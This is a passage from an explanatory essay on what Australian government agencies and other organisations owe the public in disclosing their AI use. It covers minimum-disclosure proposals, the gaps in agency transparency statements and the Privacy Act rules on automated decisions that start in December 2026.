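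People also can't ask about a system they have never heard of, a problem that a minimum owed to everyone solves. This minimum is still set relative to an audience, the whole public, and its purpose is to let people find out whether they have anything to ask. *Transparency and explainability for AI* (2026), from a roundtable at the National University of Singapore, lists four aims, two of which apply to everyone. Under these, everyone should learn about AI systems and their limitations and know when they are dealing with one. Under the other two, people affected by a system should be able to understand the outcome, and those harmed by it should be able to challenge it.

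The minimum must consist of separate facts, or organisations will write sentences like the Treasury's. Weatherall and colleagues recommend that each agency report separately whether the public interacts with its AI, whether the AI significantly affects people, and whether it makes any decisions without human intervention. Contact details for a responsible person would be a sensible addition. In 11 of the 110 statements, the agency didn't mention that it had appointed one, and in seven more it said only that it had.

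Under the minimum, the refused applicant would learn that a program had scored her application, which she might otherwise never suspect. She wouldn't learn why she was refused, and organisations may treat the minimum as all they owe. Smith and colleagues suggest calling laws that require only such notices "disclosure" laws, because "transparency" suggests that the problem has been solved.

A minimum also needs consequences for agencies that ignore it. The Australian policy and its standard include no penalties, and Weatherall and colleagues doubt that courts would enforce them. In *Most Australian government agencies aren’t transparent about how they use AI*, Bello y Villarino, Sinclair and Weatherall (2025) note that the government wanted to build public trust without legislating. But part of the minimum will gain legal force on 10 December 2026, when Australia's Privacy Act will begin requiring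 the organisations it covers, including many federal agencies, to publish information about automated decisions in their privacy policies.
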